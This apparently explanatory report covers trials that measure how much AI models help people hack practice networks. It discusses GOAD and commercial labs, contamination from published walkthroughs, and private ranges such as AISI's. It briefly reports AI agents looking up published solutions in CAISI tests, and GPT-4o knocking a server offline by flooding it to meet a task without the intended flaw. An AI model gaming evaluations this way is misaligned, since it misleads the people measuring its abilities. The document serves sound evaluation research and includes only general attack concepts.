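# Public hacking labs and training-data contamination in trials of AI cyber uplift

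## Uplift trials, practice labs and published solutions

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model helps people carry out a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with the model (the AI arm) or without it (the control arm), give both groups the same task and compare the results. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups. In a cyber uplift trial, the task is to break into a computer network, and researchers test whether the model lets people carry out attacks that they could not manage alone, or could manage only slowly.

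Nobody can run an uplift trial on a working company, so participants attack a practice network. Security professionals have already built many deliberately vulnerable machines and networks for training, and anyone can download or subscribe to them. Many of these public labs have a published walkthrough, or step-by-step solution. This is a problem for a trial because a model trained on the walkthrough may help participants by reproducing the answer, which it could not do for a network that nobody has written about. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what to do instead.

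### What a trial measures

A biology trial provides a useful model of the design. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with as many attempts as they liked. The control group could use Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other ordinary online resources, but the researchers blocked large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) on the devices and the network. The AI group could also use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone took the same four hours of LLM training before random assignment, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups.

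These uplift trials compare participants who have the internet with participants who have both the internet and a model. Control participants who find a published solution can use it unless the trial's rules forbid that. This matters a lot in hacking, where a single search may turn up a full solution to the exact exercise.

A cyber trial, such as the one by the US research institute RAND, puts a network in place of the laboratory bench. Researchers can then look at several outcomes:

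- Completion, which is the share of participants who reach the final goal. Suppose that 14 of 40 people in the AI arm take over the network and 6 of 40 in the control arm do. The uplift is then 35% minus 15%, or 20 percentage points.
- Steps reached, which is how far along the route each participant got: a first user account, a first machine, control of one part of the network, and so on.
- Time, either to the final goal or to each step on the way.

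Completion is the easiest of these to explain and often the least informative. If the target is so hard that nearly everyone fails, both arms score close to zero and the results can't show whether the model is useful. Time has a different weakness, because every trial has to end. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), people repaired vulnerable code, and the system recorded a timeout if an exercise reached 30 minutes. Data like that don't distinguish someone who needed 31 minutes from someone who would never have finished.

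Counting steps avoids some of this and also shows where the model helps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) asked participants for their best guess and their confidence at regular intervals, partly to find the point at which a model stops adding anything. To do the same in a hacking trial, researchers need to list the steps in advance, so they must already know the routes through the target. They can take the list from a public lab's documentation, but for a new network they have to write it themselves and check that no easier route exists.

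Not every study of people hacking with AI is an uplift trial in this sense. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice who used AI on hacking challenges and compared the results with those of people who had attempted a national competition. That design can show how a beginner learns, but without random assignment it cannot separate the AI's effect from the learner's talent. *Helpful or Harmful?* used a different design, in which each participant solved two exercises by hand and two with an LLM and so served as their own control. Four different exercises are harder to arrange when each is a company network that takes hours or days to break into than when each is a piece of code.

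### Why the target is a practice network, and usually a Windows one

The law is one reason to use a practice target. TryHackMe (2026), a British training platform, reminds users that the Computer Misuse Act in Britain and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States apply to what they do with its lessons, and tells them to attack only the labs it assigns or systems they have written permission to attack. Even with a company's permission, its network would make a poor target, because every participant has to face the same network in the same starting state. A real network changes by the hour, and each participant who breaks into it changes it further. Researchers can reset a practice network between sessions and plant flags in it, secret strings that prove a participant got in.

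Most of these networks run Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users, computers and permissions in company networks. Its basic unit is the domain, a collection of users, computers and other resources that are managed together. Servers called domain controllers check who is logging in and what they may do. Related domains form a tree, and trees form a forest. Bureau Veritas' *Thomas the hack engine at Max speed on the IPT tracks*, a write-up of a hacking workshop, also describes trust, which lets users in one domain gain access to resources in another. Trust matters most to an attacker because a foothold in a small, neglected domain can become a route to an important one.

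Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, explain the focus on Active Directory by noting that companies everywhere use it and ransomware gangs frequently attack it. They also describe the "assumed breach" test, the professional exercise that this sort of practice network imitates. The tester starts inside the network, on the theory that a determined attacker gets in eventually, and tries to become an administrator of the whole domain or forest. The tester usually has to chain several weaknesses together, using what they learn on one machine to get into the next.

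This chaining makes Active Directory a good subject for an uplift trial because researchers can count how many steps in the sequence each participant completes. It also makes a walkthrough unusually valuable, since much of the work in such a test is finding the weak account or machine among many, and a walkthrough identifies it.

### The ready-made targets

The best-known free example is Game of Active Directory (GOAD), an open-source lab whose code the security company Orange Cyberdefense hosts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project's page there, *GOAD (Game Of Active Directory)*, lists the full lab as five virtual machines in three domains and two forests. The project also offers smaller versions for less powerful computers and a separate challenge called NHA, which comes with no diagram and leaves users to find their own way in. The main lab has a public wiki with a map of its vulnerabilities.

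GOAD's creator, known as Mayfly, is a penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. He told Help Net Security's *GOAD* that his team needed somewhere to test a newly discovered Windows flaw and train new colleagues, and that teachers in Australia and Brazil had since adopted the lab for their classes. He meant it as a place to practise one technique after another, not as an examination. The documentation, Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD*, warns that the main labs would be "too easy" as a challenge because they contain so many vulnerabilities. It also says that Mayfly does most of the maintenance himself, about 80% of it in his own time and the rest at Orange Cyberdefense.

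GOAD's age and popularity are drawbacks in a trial of AI models. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the repository as created in September 2021, with 879 forks (copies made by other users) as of May 2025. OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory*, a register of practice targets, lists 7,946 GitHub stars for the project and a latest contribution in March 2026. So the lab has been on the open web for most of the time that companies have been collecting text to train large models.

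Mayfly has published his own walkthrough, and so have others. One of these, *GOAD*, began as private study notes and grew into a full guide. Its author adds some weaknesses to the lab by hand, because newer editions of Windows block several older attacks unless an administrator re-enables them, and he sends readers who want the default lab to Mayfly's version. A walkthrough can therefore describe a slightly different lab from the one a participant is using, and a model that had memorized it would sometimes give wrong advice.

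Much of the solution would be public even without a walkthrough. GOAD is a set of scripts that build the network automatically, and the scripts have to specify the user accounts they create and the ways they misconfigure servers. Anyone who reads them closely can work out where the weak points are, and so could a model that had trained on them.

The commercial platforms Hack The Box and TryHackMe host the vulnerable machines themselves and rank their users, so they have a reason to keep solutions from circulating, at least for a while. Hack The Box's exercises range from single machines to multi-machine "Pro Labs" that resemble company networks.

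### When users may publish a solution

Both companies rewrote their rules in 2026, and both sets of rules mainly distinguish between active and retired content. Hack The Box's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 1 April, bans users from sharing solutions, hints or flags for active content. It allows them to publish walkthroughs and videos for retired content, which the company defines as content that no longer counts towards season points or active rankings. The definition also includes the introductory machines, the lowest tier of its courses and five named "Mini Pro Labs" for which the company has issued official solutions. Users may not publish solutions to anything else, and the ban on examination solutions is permanent.

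TryHackMe has similar rules, in force since 28 August. Users may not post walkthroughs of active content, including in private chat groups and code repositories. They may publish solutions to content the company has marked as retired, and must treat anything unmarked as active. The company says examinations have "no retirement window".

People vary in how well they keep to such rules. *HackTheBox Index Page*, a personal collection of solutions, lists many machines with a note that the write-up will follow once the machine has officially retired. But on Hack The Box's own forum, a user called Wainright complained in *Live machines' writeups were not published at Internet before* that he had found many detailed solutions to machines that were still live. He was returning to the site after three years and remembered no such solutions from before. This is one user's impression, but a researcher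 who picks an active machine on the assumption that no solution exists should at least search for one first.

The platforms' other defences mostly protect the scoreboard. According to r3pek (2021), in *How to unlock WalkThroughs*, Hack The Box rotates its flags, so a leaked flag soon stops working. But the route to the flag stays the same, and a trial participant would want the route. TryHackMe compares a user's activity on the machine with that of people who solved it legitimately, and withholds points from anyone who seems to have entered an answer without doing the work. BigFawn makes clear in *Anti-Cheating explained* that users may follow a write-up on the machine. A trial that used this check would therefore catch participants who only copied answers, but not those who followed a published solution step by step.

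The terms of use of commercial labs are a further obstacle for researchers. Hack The Box forbids users to test or benchmark AI systems with its content unless they have an agreement with the company, and TryHackMe bars the use of its content to evaluate AI models. The *Terms and Conditions* (2026) of PentesterLab, a smaller Australian platform, contain a similar ban. On a plain reading, these clauses prohibit uplift trials, because the purpose of a trial is to evaluate the model. This seems to apply even if participants only use the AI in ways that TryHackMe allows learners to, such as asking it to explain a concept. A team that wants to use a commercial lab should therefore expect to negotiate. Hack The Box may have a product to offer such teams, since Hack The Box (2025) announced its own range for benchmarking AI agents. GOAD, by contrast, is released under the GPL, an open-source licence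 that lets anyone run the software for any purpose.

### How a walkthrough reaches a participant

A published solution can enter a trial through the model's training data. This training contamination happens when the developer collects web text that includes a walkthrough and the model retains some of its content. By the time of the trial, researchers can avoid it only by choosing another model or another target. Removing the walkthrough from the training data might not have helped, since a popular lab also appears in copied repositories, forum threads, course notes and video transcripts.

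The model can also find the walkthrough during the trial if it has a search tool. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI evaluation, classes this answer lookup as "solution contamination", which also covers answers left in the test environment by accident. It has caught AI agents looking up published solutions to hacking challenges in its own tests. Training contamination needs a separate name because it can occur only if the walkthrough existed before the developer finished collecting data. A lab released after the model avoids that problem, but the model may still be able to look up the lab's solution during the trial. Researchers can prevent lookup by switching off the model's web access, but this makes the trial less realistic because an actual attacker would leave it on.

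Participants can also search the web for published solutions themselves. In *Helpful or Harmful?* people had web access with and without the LLM, and in the biology trial the control arm also had ordinary web access. Of the three routes, this is the only one open to both arms. It also most resembles cheating, and researchers can deal with it by ordinary means such as a rule, a list of blocked sites or a screen recording.

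The routes overlap in practice. A participant in the AI arm may find a walkthrough, fail to understand it, and paste it into the chat for the model to explain. The uplift is then real in the sense that a control participant with the same page would have been stuck, even though the model neither reproduced the solution from its training data nor looked it up. Researchers would need a full record of searches and conversations to distinguish this case from the others.

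### What a model may know about a lab

Even if a model trained on GOAD walkthroughs, its help could still be useful evidence, because a walkthrough teaches techniques that apply outside the lab as well as details specific to it.

Some of what a GOAD walkthrough teaches works on any network. For example, people leave passwords in text files on shared drives, so an intruder who can read a shared drive should search it. A model that learned this from a walkthrough has learned something about hacking, much as a human student would, and an uplift trial should count that knowledge.

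A model could also learn the usual order of attack in practice labs and the habits of the people who build them. A lab is a puzzle designed to be solved, usually in an evening or two. *The room review process*, by Blackout, gives TryHackMe's guidance for people who submit exercises. It asks that no password-guessing step take longer than five minutes and that the passwords be near the top of the standard lists. A model that had learned this custom would tell a participant to give up on guessing after a few minutes and try something else. That is excellent advice in a lab, but it might be poor elsewhere, because a company's passwords may take longer to guess.

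Finally, some facts are true of only one lab. GOAD takes its names from *Game of Thrones*, and one of its domains is called "sevenkingdoms". If a model's output includes that name before the participant has found it, the name came from the training data, since general skill would not produce it. The name is harmless, but facts of the same kind, such as a particular user's password or the identity of the one server with a useful misconfiguration, could save a participant hours. Memory of such facts is target-specific recall, and it does not help against a network that was not in the model's training data.

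Recall of a lab can be hard to tell from general knowledge in a transcript. A name or password reveals recall because nobody could deduce it. But a suggestion to search the shared drives could come from either, and its success would look the same. The problem is worse in GOAD, where so many standard techniques work that a model with no memory of the lab will often be right at the first attempt. A quick success there is therefore weak evidence of recall.

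### The three positions

Researchers who plan an uplift trial can respond to all this in one of three ways.

- Use public labs as they are, because other people can inspect the target and repeat the trial, and because recall of one lab may add little to what a capable model can do anyway.
- Build a private range, a practice network whose design and solutions have never been public, because a model cannot have memorized what nobody has published.
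- Alter a public lab by changing its names, passwords, layout or attack paths, or take a target released after the model's training data ends, in the hope of making memorized facts useless without the cost and secrecy of a private range.

Much of the disagreement is over two factual questions, how often models recall these labs and how much that recall helps people. If recall adds little to the measured uplift, the expense of a private range is hard to justify. If it accounts for a large part, results from an unaltered public lab are weak evidence about attacks on real companies. But with a private range, readers of the study have to trust a result from a target they cannot see.

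## The case for using public labs

Happe and Cito had an AI system attack GOAD, knowing that the lab's solutions were public, and searched the logs for signs that the models had memorized them. They chose GOAD anyway because they thought simpler tests would reveal less about real networks. Their system worked without a human partner, so this wasn't an uplift trial, but most of their reasons for choosing GOAD would apply to one.

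### Realism

Happe and Cito argue that synthetic tests leave out much of what makes a live network hard to attack. In these tests, researchers typically isolate one weakness and make it behave the same way on every attempt.

One thing missing is the penalty for a wrong guess. Companies often lock an account after a few failed logins, so an attacker who gets a password wrong by one character may lose the chance to try again. If a test's designer turns lock-outs off for convenience, the attacker can keep guessing. This could matter a lot in an uplift trial, because a model's advice to try a long list of passwords would look helpful to a novice on a network without lock-outs but might ruin the attempt on one with them.

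Synthetic tests also tend to leave out chance and the activity of ordinary users. Some attacks work only occasionally, and some crash the target, which closes every route through that machine. Others require the intruder to wait until somebody connects to a shared drive or a server. GOAD runs scheduled tasks that imitate such users, typically every five minutes. Happe and Cito let each command run for up to ten minutes so that an attacker listening for these connections would catch one.

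All this is a good argument against simplified tests, but it supports public labs only indirectly, because a private range could also have lock-outs, fragile machines and simulated users. GOAD's advantage is that its developers have already done the work, and a research team with a few months and a small budget may not be able to build as much.

Realism can also add noise to a trial's results. If a machine crashes for some participants and not for others, their results depend partly on luck. Random assignment means that neither arm should be luckier on average, but researchers still need more participants to detect the same uplift.

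GOAD isn't realistic in every respect either. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a survey of the targets that AI hacking researchers use, counts 30 users and dozens of potential attack paths in GOAD. None of the targets in the survey had an active defender. Happe and Cito also report that when they used lin.security, a public Linux practice machine with many weaknesses, the models kept taking the same easy route. For later work they switched to a purpose-built set of machines with one class of weakness in each. Participants in a trial might well converge likewise on the easiest route through GOAD, and the trial would then measure uplift on that route alone.

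### Reproducibility

A reader who doubts a result from GOAD can build the network and repeat the experiment. In March 2026 Happe and Cito published a replication report describing what this requires. They identify the exact version of GOAD's code they used, since the lab keeps changing. The lab's five Windows machines took up 20 GB of memory and 103 GB of disk space. The whole set-up, including the Linux machine that runs the attacks, needs at least 48 GB of memory and roughly 190 GB of disk space. A powerful desktop computer is enough, and installation takes two or three hours.

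Happe and Cito recommend rebuilding the lab after every run because the attacks alter or damage it. An uplift trial therefore needs much more hardware than a single study of an AI system. If 80 people attack at the same time, each in a separate copy of the lab, the Windows machines alone need 1.6 terabytes of memory.

People who can't build the lab can still check the analysis. Happe and Cito released their logs, which record every prompt, every command and its result. They also released the scripts that produced the paper's tables and graphs, and a tool that replays a run on screen. So anyone who suspects that a model was recalling GOAD from its training data can examine the same evidence they did. GOAD's openness also helped Happe and Cito score the runs. They used its public configuration file to confirm the weaknesses and compromised accounts that the AI system reported, and they let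 the professional testers who assessed the runs repeat attacks on the lab.

The replication report also describes what can't be reproduced. GOAD uses evaluation copies of Windows whose licences expire after 180 days, so Happe and Cito could not supply a ready-made copy of the network. Every team has to build its own from the scripts, which rely on components from Microsoft. One of these, a graphical tool for managing databases, was no longer available when Happe and Cito ran their tests, so they removed it from the installation instructions. Its absence probably makes little difference to an attacker, but an attack could depend on the next component to disappear. Two teams that build GOAD a year apart might then get different networks from the same code.

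A build can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Sunkavally (2025), in *How to Run NodeZero® vs. GOAD*, a guide for the security company Horizon3, reports that one intended weakness was missing after installation and appeared only when he restarted the machine. In a trial, participants who began before the restart would face a harder network than those who began after it. Someone had already described this fault on GOAD's GitHub page. This is an advantage of a lab with many users, because a team with a private range has to find such faults itself.

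Even with these problems, GOAD compares well with what researchers usually provide when they build their own targets. Happe and Cito's survey covered six self-built testbeds. The researchers had released only one, listed the known vulnerabilities in two others so that someone else could reconstruct them, and described the remaining three only in outline.

The reproducibility argument is weaker for commercial labs. Happe and Cito point out that platforms such as Hack The Box and TryHackMe don't guarantee that the software on a machine will stay the same, and typically don't publish instructions for building it. A second team may find that the target has changed or be unable to access it, so results are easier to reproduce with labs that researchers can download and keep.

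A public lab makes only the target of an uplift trial reproducible. The trial also depends on human performance in both arms, and Happe and Cito call human baselines "inherently not reproducible". A second team would recruit different people and probably use a newer model, but with the same public lab it could at least rule out the network as the reason for a different result.

However, the released logs contain successful attacks on GOAD, including the passwords that the AI system recovered. Each such replication package puts more of the solution on the public web, where developers may collect it to train the next model. Happe and Cito expect public testbeds to end up in training data eventually.

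### Comparison with other studies

Researchers also use public targets because other researchers have used them. Happe and Cito's survey covers 19 papers from 2023 to May 2025, with 18 testbeds. Seven of the testbeds reused existing challenges, ten were new, and one combined two earlier testbeds. Several of the new ones still drew on public material, such as machines from VulnHub, a free collection of practice targets. But most of these targets were single machines. Only two testbeds contained a whole network, and of those only GOAD, which Happe and Cito had used themselves, ran Windows.

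Most of the other reused tasks came from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, separate puzzles that each end in a flag. *CTFusion* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the developers that have tested models on public sets of CTF challenges, but warns that contamination can inflate the scores. According to *PentestChain* (2026), reviewers at leading venues increasingly expect researchers to use standard testbeds instead of custom ones. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes CTF challenges as highly reproducible and precisely graded by difficulty, but unsuitable for judging whether a system can plan a complete attack. That is a serious weakness for uplift trials on company networks, where planning is much of the work.

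Public labs are fixed targets, so researchers can use them to compare results over time. This is a better reason to use them than custom, since the whole field might be making the same mistake. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested two generations of an AI hacking system on three public machines from earlier evaluations. The older system, with the freely available model Kimi K2.5, finished one machine and about half the subtasks on the other two. The newer system, with Claude Opus 4.8, finished all three. A new private range would have had no earlier results to compare with.

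Published walkthroughs also helped Lovelace and colleagues with scoring. For two of the machines, they drew up a checklist of subtasks from at least two independent walkthroughs before reading the transcripts, and they gave credit for other valid routes. A trial that counts steps could use the same method. The third machine got no checklist because it has several separate weaknesses and no single intended route. GOAD presents a similar difficulty because Happe and Cito found no authoritative list of its weaknesses. They could count the accounts and machines an attacker had taken over, but not the share of weaknesses the attacker had found.

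Lovelace and colleagues accept that solving a machine doesn't prove that the system reasoned its way to the solution. This is a particular problem for comparisons over time, because walkthroughs accumulate. More of them have usually been available to train newer models, so some of the apparent growth in skill could be recall.

A shared lab also doesn't guarantee comparable results. Happe and Cito gave their system a list of likely usernames, an idea they took from a GOAD walkthrough, but no working account. dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, tested nine current models on GOAD inside his own tool and gave each one an ordinary user's account at the start. Under Sunkavally's instructions, the attacker starts with no account, and every machine has the latest security updates and Microsoft's antivirus software switched on. Happe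 and Cito counted the accounts their system took over in two hours, while dos Santos timed the takeover of all three domains. Researchers who want to build on an earlier result have to copy these conditions as well as the lab.

The same caution applies to the best-known claim about GOAD. Horizon3 (2025) announced that NodeZero, its automated penetration-testing product, was the first AI to solve the lab fully, and that it had taken 14 minutes. *NodeZero Solves GOAD* compares this with 12 to 16 hours for human experts and invites readers to repeat the run. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. Customers can test it by building the lab, but they would learn only that NodeZero is fast on GOAD, because a company can tune its product on a public lab for as long as it likes before a timed run.

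Horizon3's experience with customers may be more useful here than its speed record. Sunkavally writes that the company sees the types of misconfiguration in GOAD "all the time in client environments". He has a commercial interest in the comparison, but it fits Happe and Cito's argument that the individual weaknesses in GOAD can be realistic even if no real network has so many of them in so few machines.

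Amazon used forty publicly released CTF challenges to help decide whether its Nova Premier model was safe to release (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, 2025). Evaluators gave the model each challenge's files or web address and counted how often it produced the flag in a single response. Nova Premier did better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on questions about security but showed no consistent improvement on the challenges. Amazon concluded, partly on this basis, that the model was safe to release. Krishna and colleagues value automated benchmarks because evaluators can repeat them in the same form across models and versions.

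Public targets work fairly well for showing that a model is weak, because memorized solutions could only have raised Nova Premier's score. A low score on public challenges is, if anything, stronger evidence of weakness than a low score on secret ones. However, safety filters stopped at least one of the attempts that Amazon examined in detail, so the model may be more capable than it appeared. The reasoning also doesn't apply as directly to an uplift trial, because participants in the control arm can read the walkthroughs too.

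Amazon's evaluation did treat some public material as a risk. To avoid leakage, the outside assessors who tested Nova Premier's knowledge of biology left out any question that appeared word for word in a well-known public benchmark.

### Whether recall is part of real uplift

A bolder argument is that recall belongs in the measurement, whereas the arguments above treat it as an acceptable drawback. An uplift trial is meant to estimate how much a model would help an actual attacker, who would use the same model, including everything it had learned from walkthroughs. If some of this knowledge helps against a company's network, a trial that excluded it would underestimate the uplift.

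There is decent evidence that practice material teaches skills that carry over. Happe and Cito's survey cites research showing that people apply techniques from CTF exercises in real penetration tests. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists Cipher, a system whose developers trained a small model on 300 Hack The Box write-ups. The model matched one ten times its size. This suggests that the write-ups taught it general methods, provided that the developers didn't test it on the machines the write-ups covered.

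A model might also do well because it has read about the particular software flaw in the target. *PentestEval* (2025) checked for this using custom targets with unreleased solutions. It compared flaws that became public before a model's training data ended with flaws that became public later, and found no consistent advantage on the earlier ones. So general reading about a flaw seems to have made little difference, and an attacker could use that knowledge anyway. But these models could not have read solutions to the targets, as a model may have done with GOAD.

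The argument fails when a model recalls details specific to the lab. If a model supplies a GOAD user's password from memory, the hours saved count as uplift in the trial, but an attacker who used the same model against a hospital would get no such help.

The test for a recalled fact is whether it would be of any use on a network the model has never encountered, not how specific it is. The factory-set password of a widely sold printer is just as specific as a GOAD password, but it may work in many offices, so a model that recalls it gives an attacker real help.

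Some cases are harder to classify. The AI system in Happe and Cito's study guessed passwords that combined a season and a year, a pattern that also appears in certification exams and that some employees presumably use. It also recognized the lab's *Game of Thrones* theme and proposed passwords to match. Guessing from context is a general skill that a capable attacker would use anywhere, but it should work more often in a lab whose creator chose a theme for fun than at an accounting firm.

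Developers now use CTF platforms to train AI agents as well as to test them, rewarding the agents when they succeed, according to a paper by He and colleagues. This may reinforce habits that suit only puzzles. The researchers also conclude that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what a system can do in the real world, which seems inconsistent with the idea that everything a model learns from them is real uplift.

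A defender of public labs could argue that models may also remember details of real companies, which leak information through job adverts, code repositories and old breaches. Such recall would be real uplift. But these leaks are fragments, while a GOAD walkthrough gives the whole route, so recall of the walkthrough is a poor proxy for recall of the leaks.

Researchers who rely on this argument therefore need to show that the AI arm did better because of techniques the model had learned, not because it remembered GOAD's passwords or which server was misconfigured. They can't show this with completion rates, since a participant who used a password the model remembered gets the same flag as one who got in without it.

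## The case for private ranges, and how they leak

A private range avoids this problem because its passwords, unlike GOAD's, are not on the web for a model to memorize. If the AI arm gets into an unpublished network faster, the model can't have helped by recalling the answer. Supporters of private ranges conclude that researchers can separate skill from memory only with a target that no model has seen. On such a range, the model can still use its general knowledge of hacking but can't recall details of the target.

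The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, commissioned its first custom challenges before it began adapting public ones. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that solutions to public capture-the-flag challenges are "effectively leaked online" because competitors like to publish write-ups. AISI still found the public challenges useful because the many people who had attempted them provided a ready-made human baseline.

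Leaked solutions weren't AISI's main reason for building whole ranges. Ghanem thought the institute knew better than any competition organizer which risks it wanted to model. He also complained that public challenges mostly run on Linux, make every machine visible to every other, contain few false leads and almost never include defensive monitoring. He accepted that a team could fix each of these faults. One could therefore agree with AISI about building ranges and still think recall is a minor problem.

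### What evaluators have built

Google DeepMind makes a particularly strong claim for its private tests, which Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) write "do not risk benchmark contamination" because they are new and not derived from public challenges. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* describes 50 of these challenges, which the company developed with outside organizations. The researchers started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, picked out seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for the stages where AI might cut an attacker's costs most. The challenges cover reconnaissance, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, malware development and operational security (staying hidden).

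The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it lacked the skills for real operations. Privacy hardly mattered for that conclusion because, as with Amazon's Nova Premier, memorized solutions could only have raised the score. It will matter when a later model solves most of the set and Google DeepMind wants to rule out published solutions as the explanation. By then people and models will have worked on the challenges for some time, so challenges that were new in 2025 may no longer be unknown.

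In CVE-Bench, an AI agent has to attack a server through a known software vulnerability, or CVE. CAISI's internal version keeps some of the public tasks and adds private ones. Even the private tasks use known vulnerabilities, so a model may have read about the flaw without having seen the task.

Private tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to publication. On several tasks in the internal version, CAISI found that models had produced the required effect on the server without using the intended flaw. GPT-4o, for example, knocked one server offline by flooding it with random data. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. The developers of the public CVE-Bench had been closing similar loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt their changes. A team with a wholly private benchmark would not have had this outside help.

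AISI's range "The Last Ones" is much closer to what an uplift trial would need. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, which include stealing login details, moving from machine to machine and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI refers readers to a 2026 paper by Linus Folkerts and colleagues for a fuller description.

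AISI has used the range to test AI agents working alone. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. An uplift trial on a similar range could also count the steps participants complete.

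The range is easier to attack than many real networks. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and an attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alert. In February 2025 Ghanem said realistic defensive tooling was one of the things AISI wanted in its ranges. More than a year later AISI still listed the lack of such tooling as a limitation. Realism seems to have been harder to achieve than privacy.

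### What has to stay unpublished

A network can be new in some respects and familiar in others. For a range to be private in the sense that matters to a trial, several things about it have to be unknown:

- The names of users, machines and domains. These give an attacker little direct help, but a model that recognizes one may recall everything else it has read about the same lab.
- The passwords, including any that the builders copied from an older exercise out of habit.
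- The topology, meaning which machines can reach which others. Someone who already knows it can skip most of the reconnaissance, which Ghanem considers one of the most informative parts of an attack to measure, partly because it is so tedious.
- Any custom software. If the builders borrowed a program from an old challenge, somebody may have published an analysis of it, and the reverse engineering is already done.
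- The order of the attack chain. A participant who knows that a particular type of server leads to the database will save hours even if every name and password is new.

The last item is the easiest to overlook, because a team can change everything else and leave it intact. Suppose a team builds its network from GOAD's scripts, which the licence allows and which would save a lot of work. It invents a company, renames the domains, sets new passwords and adds a few machines. Nobody has published this network, but for the purposes of the trial it is an altered lab rather than a private range, because the scripts also determine which account has rights over which server, and renaming doesn't change those relationships. A model that had memorized a GOAD walkthrough might not recognize the company but might still suggest the right second move once it saw the result of the first.

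Builders also borrow in less obvious ways. Ghanem observes that people who make new challenges often draw inspiration from existing ones, and in their survey, Happe and Cito found public material in several supposedly new testbeds. Programs that generate ranges automatically typically combine vulnerabilities from a fixed stock, so if the program is public, a model may know the stock even though it hasn't seen the combination. Ghanem objects to such programs because they produce incoherent networks. In a real company, a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network is arranged, and he thinks it is very hard to include clues like that without designing the network as a whole.

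A team that claims to have a private range should therefore be able to say where each script, program and configuration file came from.

AISI's publications show how much an owner can disclose without revealing the range's solution. They include the number of steps and machines, the classes of technique involved, and a chart with named milestones. A model trained on them would learn the rough order of the attack, which a competent attacker could probably guess anyway, but not which account or machine leads to the next stage.

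### Cost and build time

Some of the best public cost figures come from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI. DSIT (2025) awarded a £999,600 contract for scenarios that imitate attacks on company networks. For that price, the supplier also had to provide a working solution to each task, an automatic grader, human baselines and an estimate of the expertise each task required. DSIT (2025) awarded Hack The Box a similar contract, worth £590,500, for scenarios based on critical national infrastructure.

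Separate challenges aren't cheap either. DSIT (2025) commissioned a set of custom capture-the-flag tests for £545,000, and DSIT (2024) agreed to pay about £440,000 for a project that included "structured non-public" ones. The four contracts total nearly £2.6 million. None of the notices names The Last Ones, so these figures indicate the general cost of such work, not the price of that range.

Build times are harder to establish. The contract for company networks ran for seven weeks, from 13 March to 30 April 2025, and the one for infrastructure ran for six months. These are contract dates, and a supplier might have started from existing material or finished late. Procurement also takes time. The first contract ended a little over four months after the deadline for bids, and the second ended nearly nine months after its deadline.

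Much of a range's expense comes from features that a simple challenge lacks. Ghanem explains that a challenge needs only a handful of containers (lightweight, isolated software environments) with simple connections between them, whereas a range needs firewalls between its sections, several operating systems, defensive tools, and a way to check that the attacker achieved a real effect. AISI chose to run virtual machines on its own powerful servers for more control over the network. Ghanem suspects that few good ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real systems, and he thinks this is probably how it should be.

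An uplift trial also has to run many copies of the range at once, which adds to the cost. The Last Ones has about four times as many machines as GOAD. If its machines needed as much memory on average as GOAD's, running copies for 80 participants at the same time would take about 6.4 terabytes. A team could instead build a range of four or five machines with one well-designed attack chain and keep it just as secret, but the test would be less realistic.

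Teams can also buy private ranges from commercial suppliers. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026), a datasheet from an American security company, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones, and quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. Hack The Box's competing product has thousands of continuously updated targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025). These suppliers profit when customers believe that ordinary tests are inadequate, which is a reason for some scepticism when they say so. SpecterOps' datasheet, dated April 2026, describes long attack chains as an area where current models struggle, but Mythos Preview, announced the same month, finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones.

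### How use wears out privacy

The main objection to private ranges is that they stop being private once somebody uses them. Every participant sees the network, and every model that helps a participant is exposed to it too. If a description reaches the open web, the owner cannot take it back.

Most of this leakage is harmless to the first trial on a new range. The model finished training before the first participant logged in, so its training data can't include anything that leaks during the trial, unless the provider switches to a newer model partway through. The leaks can affect the next trial, or anyone who later uses the range to test a newer model. The objection's seriousness therefore depends largely on how often the owner plans to reuse the range, and the owner will want to reuse it because it costs close to £1 million.

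#### Participants

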